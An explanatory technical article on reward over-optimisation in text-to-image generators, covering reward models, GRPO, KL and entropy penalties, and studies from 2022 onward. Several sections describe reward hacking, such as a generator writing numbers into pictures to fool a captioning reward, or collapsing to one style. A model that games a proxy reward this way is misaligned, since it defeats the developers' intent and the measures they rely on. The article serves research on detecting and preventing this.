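# Reward over-optimisation in image generators trained on human preferences, and the KL and entropy penalties used against it

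## How an image generator is trained on human preferences

Text-to-image generators are neural networks that make a picture from a written prompt. Developers often finish such a generator by training it to score well on a reward model, a second network that predicts which pictures people prefer. Reward over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the score but makes the pictures worse. They may pick up artefacts, lose detail or stray from the prompt. In a related failure, diversity collapse, the generator returns nearly the same picture every time for a given prompt. Many papers call both problems reward hacking. Developers counter them with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward more the further the generator's output distribution moves from the one it had before reward training, or with an entropy bonus, which raises the reward when the generator spreads probability over many outputs.

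An image generator is trained in two stages. Pre-training uses a huge, loosely filtered collection of images and gives the generator its general knowledge. Post-training is much shorter and concentrates the generator on pictures that people want. McAllister, Aittala and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models*, point out that the pre-training objective has a single best solution, determined by the data, so it keeps correcting every aspect of the output. Post-training has no such constraint. Nobody can write a formula for the "true reward", such as beauty or good composition, so developers optimise a proxy reward, and aspects of the image that the proxy does not measure can drift. For example, a reward for legible lettering can make the picture as a whole look worse. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*,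 count more than 200 papers since mid-2025 on one family of these training methods and judge image reward models especially easy to exploit.

### From noise to picture in random steps

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During pre-training, a fixed procedure adds Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) to a real image, a little at a time, until nothing of the image remains, and the network learns to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and works back to a clean image, x₀. At each step the network takes the current noisy image xₜ, the prompt c and the step number t, and computes where the slightly cleaner image should lie. The sampler then adds some fresh noise around that point:

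xₜ₋₁ ~ N( μ_θ(xₜ, c, t), σₜ²·I )

Here N is a Gaussian distribution. The network, with weights θ, computes its mean μ_θ, and a preset schedule sets its variance σₜ². The I means that each number in the image receives independent noise with the same variance.

This form is what lets reinforcement learning in. A method that makes good outputs more probable has to know how probable an output was to begin with. For a finished picture that number is out of reach, because a diffusion model can arrive at the same picture along countless noisy paths. For a single step it takes one line:

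log p_θ(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ_θ(xₜ, c, t)‖² / (2σₜ²) + constant

A denoising step is more probable the closer it lands to the mean the generator predicts. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treated the generator as a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that picks actions. The policy's input is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its action is the next, cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step but the last, when a reward model or another program scores the finished picture.

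Reward training can shift the means of these Gaussians but not their width. The randomness of each step therefore stays constant even as the finished pictures become more alike, as Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*.

Flow models are closely related to diffusion models but need one extra technique. Training mixes an image x₀ with a sample of pure noise x₁ along a straight line, xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁, where t now runs from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the velocity x₁ − x₀ from the mixture alone. Many different images could produce the same mixture, so the network's best prediction is the average of their velocities. To generate an image, the sampler starts at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity backwards in small steps to t = 0.

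That procedure is deterministic after the starting noise, so there are no random actions to reinforce. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved this with a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step and corrects the direction of travel to compensate, so that at every t the noisy images have the same overall distribution as before. Each step is then a Gaussian whose mean depends on the learned velocity, as in a diffusion model. They also found that rough images are good enough for training, so they sampled in 10 steps during training and returned to the usual 40 for the finished model.

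Some generators build a picture out of discrete tokens, as a language model builds a sentence. In these generators, each token is an action, and the network outputs its probability directly.

### Fitting a reward model to people's choices

People are poor at giving pictures absolute marks and better at choosing between two, so most reward models learn from pairs. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If a reward model gives two images for the same prompt the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

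P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two images with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring image a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the choices people made, by minimising the average of −log P over all recorded pairs. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding ten points to every image's score for a prompt would not change the probabilities.

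Five rewards recur throughout this literature. Three of them are learned from human choices:

- PickScore comes from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, who built a web app where people typed prompts and picked the better of two images. They used over half a million of these choices to fine-tune CLIP, a network that turns texts and images into comparable vectors.
- HPS (Human Preference Score) is also a fine-tuned CLIP. According to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025), the first version drew on choices from a Discord community with a strong bias towards certain styles, and the second used contract workers instead. The third version, which Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, describe, rests on a larger vision-language model and 1.17 million comparisons.
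- ImageReward, from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, uses 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators, who ranked between four and nine images per prompt.

The other two follow rules:

- GenEval, a benchmark by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, runs an object detector over the picture to check that the right objects are there in the right number, colour and position. Flow-GRPO's version gives part marks, so three giraffes where the prompt asked for four earn 0.75.
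- The OCR reward (for optical character recognition) compares the lettering in the picture with the text in the prompt. It equals one minus the number of single-character corrections needed, divided by the length of the text, and never falls below zero.

Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore, a learned reward model, predicted held-out human choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for people they recruited as expert judges and 56.8% for random guessing, which exceeded 50% because of how they scored ties. The judges, who were the researchers' friends and colleagues, had not written the prompts and did not know what the user had in mind. Even so, the results suggest that human preferences are a noisy target. In the ImageReward data, two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs. Ma and colleagues got much better agreement by vetting their annotators and collecting 9 to 19 judgements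 per pair, and they trained only on the pairs with the clearest verdicts.

For training, a reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs matters less than its reliability on unfamiliar images and its freedom from bias. The older reward models learned mostly from the output of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, and its variants, and Ma and colleagues note that nobody has established how well they work on other images. Reward training pushes the generator towards images with unusually high scores, which can include images unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its scores are close to arbitrary. Training for long enough also turns a small bias in the reward model into a large one in the generator. Kirstain and colleagues found that PickScore sometimes chose the prettier image over the one that matched the prompt, which matters little when PickScore ranks a handful of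 candidates but could matter a good deal over thousands of updates.

Rule-based rewards also have flaws. GenEval agrees with human annotators on 83% of images, close to the 88% at which the annotators agree with each other, but its detector has trouble with overlapping objects of the same type, objects with holes in them and clip art. GenEval also doesn't measure image quality, so an ugly picture of four giraffes can score as well as an attractive one.

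### Policy gradients and GRPO

In a policy gradient method, the generator makes some images and the reward model scores them. The method then updates the generator's weights so that each random step towards a good image becomes slightly more probable and each step towards a bad one slightly less. If the steps are Gaussian, the update moves each step's mean towards the sampled value when the image is good and away from it when the image is bad. The method doesn't need the derivative of the reward, so it works with an object detector as well as with a neural network.

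The image is scored only at the end, and the usual methods assign that score equally to all the steps, including those that made no difference or did harm. McAllister and colleagues estimate that close to half of the individual updates may work against the reward. The updates raise the reward on average, but they also add noise that changes the generator in ways the reward does not measure. The researchers think this noise is one cause of drifting styles and, over long runs, of artefacts.

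"Good" and "bad" need a baseline. If every image for a prompt scores about 21, a score of 21 is no reason to reinforce anything. Earlier methods trained a separate network, often as large as the policy, to estimate the score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching mathematics to a language model, dropped that network and introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The policy produces a group of G outputs for the same prompt, and each output's advantage is its score relative to the group:

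Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Training raises the probability of the steps that led to an image with a positive advantage, in proportion to that advantage. *DeepSeekMath* argues that comparing outputs for the same prompt suits reward models well, since they were trained on such comparisons.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, small differences in score can produce the same advantages as large ones. Four images that score 20, 21, 21 and 22 get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, and so do four images that score 21.00, 21.01, 21.01 and 21.02. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the resulting bias for language models, where prompts whose outputs hardly differ in score get extra weight. With a learned reward for images, a gap of a hundredth of a point may be only error in the reward model, but GRPO reinforces it as strongly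 as a real difference in quality.

GRPO also limits how far one update can move the policy. It compares each step's probability under the new weights with its probability under the weights that produced the image, and stops rewarding changes once that ratio leaves a narrow band around one. This keeps training stable but does not prevent over-optimisation, because the weights used for comparison change along with the policy, so many small changes can add up to a large one. Keeping the policy near its starting point requires a penalty for moving away from a fixed model.

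### KL divergence, entropy and the penalised objective

That fixed point is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the generator from before reward training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained distribution p has moved from the reference distribution p_ref:

KL(p‖p_ref) = Σ p(x)·log( p(x) / p_ref(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The measure is asymmetric because it averages over the trained model's outputs. It is large when the trained model often produces something that the reference model almost never produced. If the trained model instead stops producing something that the reference model produced half the time, and the other half keeps its proportions, the measure is only log 2, or about 0.69.

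Entropy measures spread without any reference model:

H(p) = −Σ p(x)·log p(x)

The entropy H is zero if the generator always gives the same output, and is highest, at log n, when all n possible outputs are equally probable. An entropy bonus adds a multiple of H to the reward.

For an image generator, computing the KL divergence by summing over all pictures is infeasible, but the divergence between two Gaussian denoising steps with the same variance is just the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance. Liu and colleagues penalise this quantity at every step, so in practice Flow-GRPO's KL penalty discourages the model from predicting velocities that differ from the reference model's. Summed over all steps, the quantity measures the divergence between whole denoising paths, which is never smaller than the divergence between the finished pictures.

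Training with a KL penalty then means maximising

J(p) = E[r] − β·KL(p‖p_ref)

where E[r] is the average proxy reward of the policy's outputs and β sets the price of moving away. The best possible p has an exact formula, and the derivation is short. It appears in much this form in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026). Write both terms as sums over outputs and take −β outside:

J(p) = −β·Σ p(x)·log( p(x) / [p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β)] )

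The expression in square brackets would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Let Z be its sum over all x, and define

p*(x) = p_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Substituting p*·Z for the bracket gives

J(p) = β·log Z − β·KL(p‖p*)

The first term does not depend on p. The second is never positive and equals zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the only optimum.

Physicists call this shape the Gibbs or Boltzmann distribution, as *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives it as the target of penalised training for diffusion models. The result holds whatever the source of the reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives it by another route and applies it to both human-preference and rule-based rewards.

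Under the formula, training multiplies the odds between any two pictures by exp(difference in reward / β). Two pictures with the same reward therefore keep the odds they had in the reference model, and a picture that the reference model could never produce stays impossible. A very large β leaves the odds almost unchanged. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring pictures.

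The formula gives the end point of training, but a real run may stop well short of it because the network and the number of updates are limited. The derivation also uses only the proxy reward r, not people's actual opinions of the pictures.

### An invented example

Suppose a prompt can produce three kinds of image. Kind A is plain, kind B is better, and kind C contains a rare artefact that the reward model overrates. The numbers in this example are made up.

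| Kind | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain) | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B (better) | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| C (overrated artefact) | 0.01 | 2 | −1 |

The reward model correctly judges 99% of the generator's initial output. Putting these numbers into the formula for p* gives the best policy at each penalty strength. The last two columns use natural logarithms, and the entropy is calculated over the three kinds.

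| β | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true value | KL from reference | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 45% | 50% | 4.7% | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 63% | 16% | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 1.5% | 34% | 64% | 1.63 | −0.30 | 2.68 | 0.71 |

The proxy reward increases with each row down the table. The true value also rises at first, peaks at about 0.50 near β = 0.63, and then falls sharply. Early on, most of the gain in proxy reward comes from replacing A with B, which is a real improvement. Later there is little A left to replace, and the gain comes from replacing B with C. Someone who watched only the proxy reward would not see this change.

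C stays rare for as long as it does because it was rare in the reference model, where B is 29 times as common. C's one-point advantage in reward outweighs that ratio only when exp(1/β) exceeds 29, which happens when β is below about 0.30. The KL penalty does not measure whether C is bad. It works here only because the reward model's mistake favours something the reference model seldom produced. An entropy bonus does not offer this protection because it ignores the reference probabilities. If the artefact had been common in the reference model, the KL penalty would have done much less.

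### Worse pictures, fewer pictures and the word exploration

Over-optimisation and diversity collapse are different failures. They often occur together, but the example can produce each without the other. At β = 0.25, the average picture is worse than a plain one, but entropy is higher than it was before training, so the pictures have not become less varied. If C is removed, the reward model is right about everything that remains, and every gain in reward is a true gain. At β = 0.25, the generator then produces B 96% of the time, and entropy falls from 0.60 to 0.18.

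Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make the general argument, writing about language models, in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If the objective contains only the expected reward, the optimal model produces only the highest-scoring output, or outputs if several tie. This holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly and training samples every possible output evenly. A better reward model therefore can't prevent diversity collapse. Preventing it requires a term that scores the distribution as a whole, such as the KL penalty.

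Flow-GRPO's experiments show both failures in a real generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, after training without a KL penalty. With GenEval as the reward, the generator learned to count and place objects, but its score on DeQA, an automatic measure of image quality, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With PickScore as the reward, the DeQA score stayed high, at 4.16, but different starting noise led to nearly identical pictures in a single style. Liu and colleagues suspect that the quality measures stayed high partly because they overlap with PickScore, so this run is stronger evidence that variety was lost than that quality survived.

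Discussions of both failures often use the word "exploration", which has at least three meanings in these papers. The first is varied sampling during training, which GRPO needs because if all the images in a group are the same, they get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Liu and colleagues use the word in this sense when they control exploration through the amount of noise in their sampler. The second is distance from the reference model, as when a paper says that a weaker KL penalty leaves the policy more room to explore. Sometimes the word just means that the finished generator produces varied images.

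These can change independently. A sampler can add plenty of noise at every step of training while the policy learns to turn all of it into the same portrait. In the example, the policy at β = 0.25 is far from the reference model and more varied than it. With an even smaller β, the policy would be further away and hardly varied at all. The opposite of exploration, exploitation, is also ambiguous. It means shifting probability towards the images that already score best, which is how B gains on A and also how C gains on B.

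## 2022 to 2024: the first failures and the first KL penalties

The first systematic measurements of over-optimisation came from language models. Tracking true quality over a training run takes a great many human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a reward model in place of human judges.

### A measurable turning point

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during training.

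They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. The reinforcement learning used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm related to GRPO that also limits the size of each update. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. The distance between the selected answers and the original model has an exact formula, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000.

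In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score R:

Best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold very close to that point.

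Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mostly because the proxy fails on outputs unlike its training data. They give the example of a proxy trained on answers where longer was always better, which keeps rewarding length long after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy would not necessarily cause a fall. If the proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and true scores are also normally distributed, then picking outputs with high proxy scores partly means picking those with high noise. True quality then rises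 more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls.

Later work confirmed the general shape but left the details less settled. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the logarithmic reinforcement learning curve to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, did about equally well, so the data do not distinguish between the two. There is also no clean rule for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied it without finding an explicit law.

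### A penalty that behaved like stopping early

Most of these runs had no KL penalty, but in a separate experiment Gao and colleagues added one and varied its weight. At any given KL from the starting model, the penalised runs reached a higher proxy score than the unpenalised run but no higher gold score. The penalty only made the gold score level off at a smaller KL, an effect they described as "akin to early stopping". On this evidence, a developer could get the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping at the right moment.

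The researchers warned that the finding might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training. PPO also complicates the finding because its limit on each update already slows the growth of KL. In these runs, that limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, and the researchers did not know why.

They also cautioned against using KL to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same gain. A model can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

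The experiment uses a gold model in place of a person, so it leaves out any mismatch between what labellers choose and what they want. It also deals with text, not images. Researchers argued in 2025 and 2026 over whether the early-stopping result holds for image generators, but it influenced image work almost at once.

### Noise and written numbers

Black and colleagues developed denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO) and tested it on rewards that are hard to express in a prompt. One was incompressibility, the size of the picture after JPEG compression. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned to add sharp edges and fine-grained noise to its animals, both of which JPEG compresses poorly. With more training, the animals disappeared and only noise remained. The reward accurately measured what the researchers asked for, but file size leaves out everything else that people want from a picture of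 an animal.

In another experiment, the vision-language model LLaVA described each picture, and the reward was the similarity between the description and the prompt. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many. One image has the words "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles. LLaVA based its description on the lettering, a known weakness of such models.

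A milder drift appeared with prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The pictures matched the prompts much better after training, but nearly all of them also became more cartoonish, an unrequested change. Black and colleagues guess that most pictures of animals doing human things in the pre-training data are cartoons, or that LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily.

For each method, they looked through the saved versions of the model and picked the last one before the images began to deteriorate. They did not try to solve over-optimisation itself, citing Gao and colleagues for the view that a KL penalty might do no better. Their sample images therefore show what these rewards can achieve when a person chooses which version of the model to use.

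Later experiments suggest that fixing one exploitable flaw in a reward does not prevent over-optimisation. An object detector counts animals much more directly than LLaVA's descriptions do, but image quality still fell as counting improved in Flow-GRPO's run with such a detector.

DDPO also failed in a different way when Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PRDP*, trained it on more than 100,000 prompts with the second version of the Human Preference Score (HPSv2) as the reward. The score on the training prompts fell from the original model's 0.269 to 0.246. Some of the images were pure noise, but because the proxy reward itself fell, this was a training failure rather than over-optimisation. Deng and colleagues suspect the problem was DDPO's baseline, which is the running average reward for each prompt, because each prompt came up only about five times in the run. Removing the per-prompt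 baseline made DDPO unstable on 45 prompts as well, which supports their explanation. GRPO avoids this problem by sampling a group of images for each prompt.

### The first KL penalty for images

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, developed a similar policy gradient method at the same time as Black and colleagues, and added a KL penalty. They wanted to limit the divergence between the trained model's finished images and the pre-trained model's. That divergence cannot be computed directly, so they penalised the sum of the KL divergences at each denoising step instead.

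This works because the sum can never be smaller than the quantity they cared about. The argument has two parts. Both models start from the same distribution of pure noise, and each step depends only on the current noisy image and the prompt. The probability of a whole path is therefore a product of step probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and

KL(whole paths) = sum over steps of the average KL(trained step ‖ pre-trained step)

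The average runs over the noisy images that the trained model actually passes through. The probability of a path is also the probability of its finished image multiplied by the probability of the route, given that image. Taking logarithms again,

KL(whole paths) = KL(finished images) + average KL(routes, given the finished image)

The last term cannot be negative. Keeping the sum over steps small therefore keeps the divergence between finished images small too.

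The bound can be loose. Suppose the pre-trained model reaches every picture by two equally likely routes, and the trained model always takes one of them. The finished pictures are as varied as before, but the divergence between paths is log 2, about 0.69, and the penalty applies to all of it. Researchers have mostly accepted this looseness. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) still uses the divergence between paths in place of the divergence between finished pictures, for the same reason.

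Fan and colleagues also simplified the penalty's gradient to save computation. Changing the weights alters both each denoising step and the noisy images that later steps receive, but their gradient for the penalty ignores the second effect.

Their main experiment compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates a fixed set of images made by the original model and gives more weight to those with higher rewards. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ImageReward as the reward model, and trained separately on each of four prompts, which asked for a green rabbit, a cat with a dog, four wolves in a park, and a dog on the moon. Both methods used 20,000 images and a KL penalty. The reinforcement learning model kept producing new images to learn from, so it could build on its own improvements.

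Reinforcement learning reached higher ImageReward scores than supervised training. The supervised model often produced over-saturated colours, and an automatic predictor of aesthetic quality sometimes scored it below the original model. Eight people compared 160 images from each method and preferred those from reinforcement learning for both prompt matching and image quality. This is decent evidence for training on newly generated images, but it is little evidence about the effect of the KL penalty, because both methods used one.

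*DPOK* tested its KL penalty on a single prompt, the green rabbit. Reinforcement learning without the penalty could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes, while the model trained with it scored well on both ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor. In supervised training, the penalty made the pictures look better but generally lowered the reward. Fan and colleagues attributed the difference to the images each penalty covers. The supervised penalty applies only to a fixed set of images, while the reinforcement learning penalty applies to new images at every update.

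Training on many prompts at once also raised the ImageReward score. On 104 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, the average rose from 0.22 to 0.55, while the aesthetic score went from 5.39 to 5.43. On 183 test prompts from DrawBench, ImageReward rose from 0.13 to 0.58, and the aesthetic score again barely changed. Fan and colleagues report no unpenalised run on these prompts, so it is hard to know how much the penalty contributed.

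Staying close to the pre-trained model is not always desirable. Given the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to draw whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After training, it drew flowers, which the reward model correctly scored higher: the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12. A strong enough penalty for departing from the pre-trained model would have preserved the mistake.

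Black and colleagues ran DDPO without a KL penalty on nearly the same four prompts as *DPOK* and got better scores than *DPOK* had reported. On the wolf prompt, over-optimisation began within 25,000 scored images, with the aesthetic score falling as training on ImageReward continued, but they considered it neither severe nor unreasonably fast. They trained one model for all four prompts and used their own settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty, though it suggests that a short run can do without one.

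### Following the gradient of the reward

Policy gradient methods use only the score of each image. If the reward model is a neural network, a developer can also calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score, and carry that information back through the sampler to the generator's weights. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which works this way and reached much higher rewards than earlier methods.

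A DRaFT model trained with a predictor of aesthetic quality as its reward ended up generating a single high-scoring image. The DRaFT paper treats this as a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards, and suggests that fast optimisers could help researchers find those deficiencies and build better rewards.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, reject that diagnosis. They argue that the training objective is at fault, and prove that training an image generator on the average reward alone leads it to produce only the single highest-scoring image, however good the reward model is. Korbak and colleagues had argued the same for language models. The DRaFT researchers had tried randomly switching off parts of the reward model during training, but this does not help, because the result is another reward function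 with its own best image.

Jena and colleagues call their result the inevitability of reward hacking, but they prove only that the generator loses variety. Whether the surviving image is a bad one depends on the reward model's errors. The proof also assumes unlimited training and a model with unlimited capacity, whereas real runs stop earlier. Jena and colleagues still found severe collapse in practice, even when they trained only LoRA weights, a small set of weights added to the frozen original network.

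Both diagnoses can be right, since a better reward model would improve the picture that training converges on without bringing back the variety. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) combines the reward gradient with a KL penalty to preserve the naturalness and diversity of the pre-trained model.

### How strong should the penalty be?

Deng and colleagues gave an early demonstration of what the weight does. Their method, PRDP (proximal reward difference prediction), starts from the known optimum of the KL-penalised objective. At that optimum, any two denoising paths a and b for the same prompt satisfy

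log( p(a)/p_ref(a) ) − log( p(b)/p_ref(b) ) = (r_a − r_b)/β

where r_a and r_b are the rewards of the two finished images. Training samples pairs of images and adjusts the generator to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. If the equation holds exactly for every pair, the generator has reached the optimum. The method therefore turns reinforcement learning into a regression problem, and it stayed stable on the 100,000 prompts where DDPO had failed.

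The PRDP paper tested its KL penalty with a reward that is easy to exploit, the LAION aesthetic predictor. The predictor scores a picture without seeing the prompt, so a generator can ignore the prompt without lowering its score. Training used the names of 45 common animals as prompts and ran for 250 rounds, with 512 scored images in each. DDPO, which has no KL penalty, ended up drawing similar images for every animal. PRDP with a KL weight of β = 0.1 did the same and reached an even higher aesthetic score. With β = 10, it drew the right animals and still clearly improved on the original model's aesthetic score. Its images also still matched their prompts when scored with HPSv2 and PickScore, which take the prompt into account and were not used in training.

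DDPO differs from PRDP in more than its penalty, so comparing the two values of β is a better way to judge the penalty's effect. The stronger penalty helped over a training run of fixed length, but this comparison does not show that it beat early stopping. That would require comparing the β = 10 model with an earlier checkpoint of the β = 0.1 model at the same aesthetic score.

The paper's main results used weights of 0.00003 and 0.000003, not β = 10. Some of that gap comes from units, as HPSv2 scores differ by hundredths where aesthetic scores can differ by whole points, but this cannot explain a factor of more than 300,000. Copying the number is also risky because the code in the paper averages the log-probabilities over the 50 denoising steps, whereas the equation adds them up. β = 10 in the code therefore corresponds to β = 0.2 in the equation.

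Jena and colleagues found that a KL penalty weight that works for one generator can fail on another, even with the same training method. They added the penalty to DRaFT and tried eight weights from 0.1 to 50 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL. SDXL produced high-quality images at a weight of 10, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. The two generators have the same basic architecture and differ mainly in size and in the extra information SDXL receives about image dimensions.

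They explain that the effect of a given penalty weight depends on the network. Their penalty is the squared difference between the two models' noise predictions, and the same difference can correspond to quite different changes in the pictures and quite different pressure on the network's parameters during training. The direction of the failure is still odd, because in theory a very strong penalty should just return the pre-trained model, which works well. Stable Diffusion 1.4 collapsed instead, which suggests unstable training more than a bad optimum.

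Finding the right penalty weight takes a lot of compute because each setting needs its own training run. Each run took four hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors, or 32 GPU-hours. Testing eight weights on two generators with two reward models would take 1,024 GPU-hours, even without varying the prompts or the learning rate.

The same trade-off later appeared in materials design. *Accelerating inverse materials design using generative diffusion models with reinforcement learning* (2025) trained a diffusion model to propose crystal structures. A large KL weight kept the proposed compositions varied but slowed the gains in reward, and with no penalty the model could drift so far that it stopped producing chemically reasonable crystals. Some later work has also moved away from a single fixed weight. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), for instance, the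 strength of the penalty depends on each image's reward.

### Adjusting the sampler instead

Jena and colleagues had two further objections to the KL penalty. First, it applies equally to all denoising steps, although early steps settle the broad composition of a picture and late steps fill in the detail. To keep compositions varied, the early steps need the most protection. Second, the penalty pulls the generator back towards the styles of the pre-trained model, including those that people dislike.

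Their alternative, Annealed Importance Guidance, leaves training alone and changes how the finished model makes a picture. At each step t the sampler mixes the predictions of the pre-trained model and the reward-trained one:

prediction = γ(t)·(pre-trained prediction) + (1 − γ(t))·(reward-trained prediction)

The share γ(t) is 1 at the start, when the image is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end. The pre-trained model therefore determines roughly what the picture will be, and the reward-trained model finishes it. A user can try different schedules for γ without retraining, but the sampler has to run both networks at every step where it mixes them.

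They compared this with the KL penalty and with DRaFT's simpler trick of multiplying the added LoRA weights by a constant between 0 and 1. For both generators and both reward models, their method gave the best combinations of reward and variety among the methods compared. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people also preferred its images to those of plain DRaFT for diversity and quality, with no loss in how well the images matched the prompts.

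The evidence against the KL penalty is weaker than it seems. The participants compared the new method with unpenalised DRaFT, not with the penalised models. All the training runs also computed gradients for both the reward and the penalty through the last denoising step only. The penalty therefore affected the early steps, where the researchers say protection matters most, only indirectly through the shared weights. A penalty with gradients at every step, as in *DPOK*, might have done better.

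### Blaming the training method

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, looked for causes in the learning algorithm. They named two.

The first concerns inductive bias, the assumptions built into a method. A diffusion model generates an image step by step, but the usual reward is computed only from the finished image. Zhang and colleagues argue that this mismatch encourages overfitting to the final score. Their method, TDPO, trains a small extra network, the critic, to estimate a reward for every intermediate noisy image. It then updates the generator one denoising step at a time.

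The second is primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement learning systems to overfit to their earliest experience. Zhang and colleagues looked for it in the critic by dividing its neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose output is always zero. Resetting the dormant neurons to random values made over-optimisation worse, although earlier research had found such neurons harmful and recommended resetting them. Resetting all the neurons also made over-optimisation worse, though less so, while resetting only the active ones helped. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the dormant neurons act as a kind of regularisation and the active ones carry the primacy bias. Their full method, TDPO-R, resets the active neurons every ten rounds.

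There was no gold model, so over-optimisation was measured by training on one reward model and evaluating with others. If the aesthetic score goes up while ImageReward stalls or falls, the generator is probably exploiting the aesthetic predictor. TDPO and TDPO-R did better on this test than DDPO and AlignProp, which follows the reward gradient as DRaFT does. The images were consistent with this result. At the same aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp used one fixed painting style, and DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even for "shark". TDPO and TDPO-R produced both paintings and photographs, with more suitable backgrounds.

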